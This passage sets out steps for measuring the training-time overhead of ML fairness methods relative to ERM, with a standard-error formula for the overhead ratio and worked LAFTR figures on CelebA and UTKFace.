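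7. Record each run's accuracy, results by group and fairness gap next to its time. DRO's result on Law School shows how misleading a time can be without them.

8. Record peak memory. On an RTX 4090, a graph-editing method called EDITS ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs, so Liu and colleagues could report no time for it at all.

9. Add up the time of every run in the search, including failed and abandoned ones, and do the same for ERM. Report the number of settings and random starts alongside the totals.

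The team should give the overhead ratio with its uncertainty. If the average times are $m_F$ for the fairness method and $m_E$ for ERM, with standard deviations $s_F$ and $s_E$ over $n$ runs each, the ratio's standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{m_F}{m_E}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_F^2}{m_F^2} + \frac{s_E^2}{m_E^2}\right)}$$

If the published spreads for LAFTR are standard deviations, its training-time ratio is 1.555 on CelebA, with a standard error of 0.004, and 1.03 on UTKFace, with a standard error of 0.025. Five runs were therefore enough to measure the overhead precisely on CelebA, but not to tell whether there was any on UTKFace.
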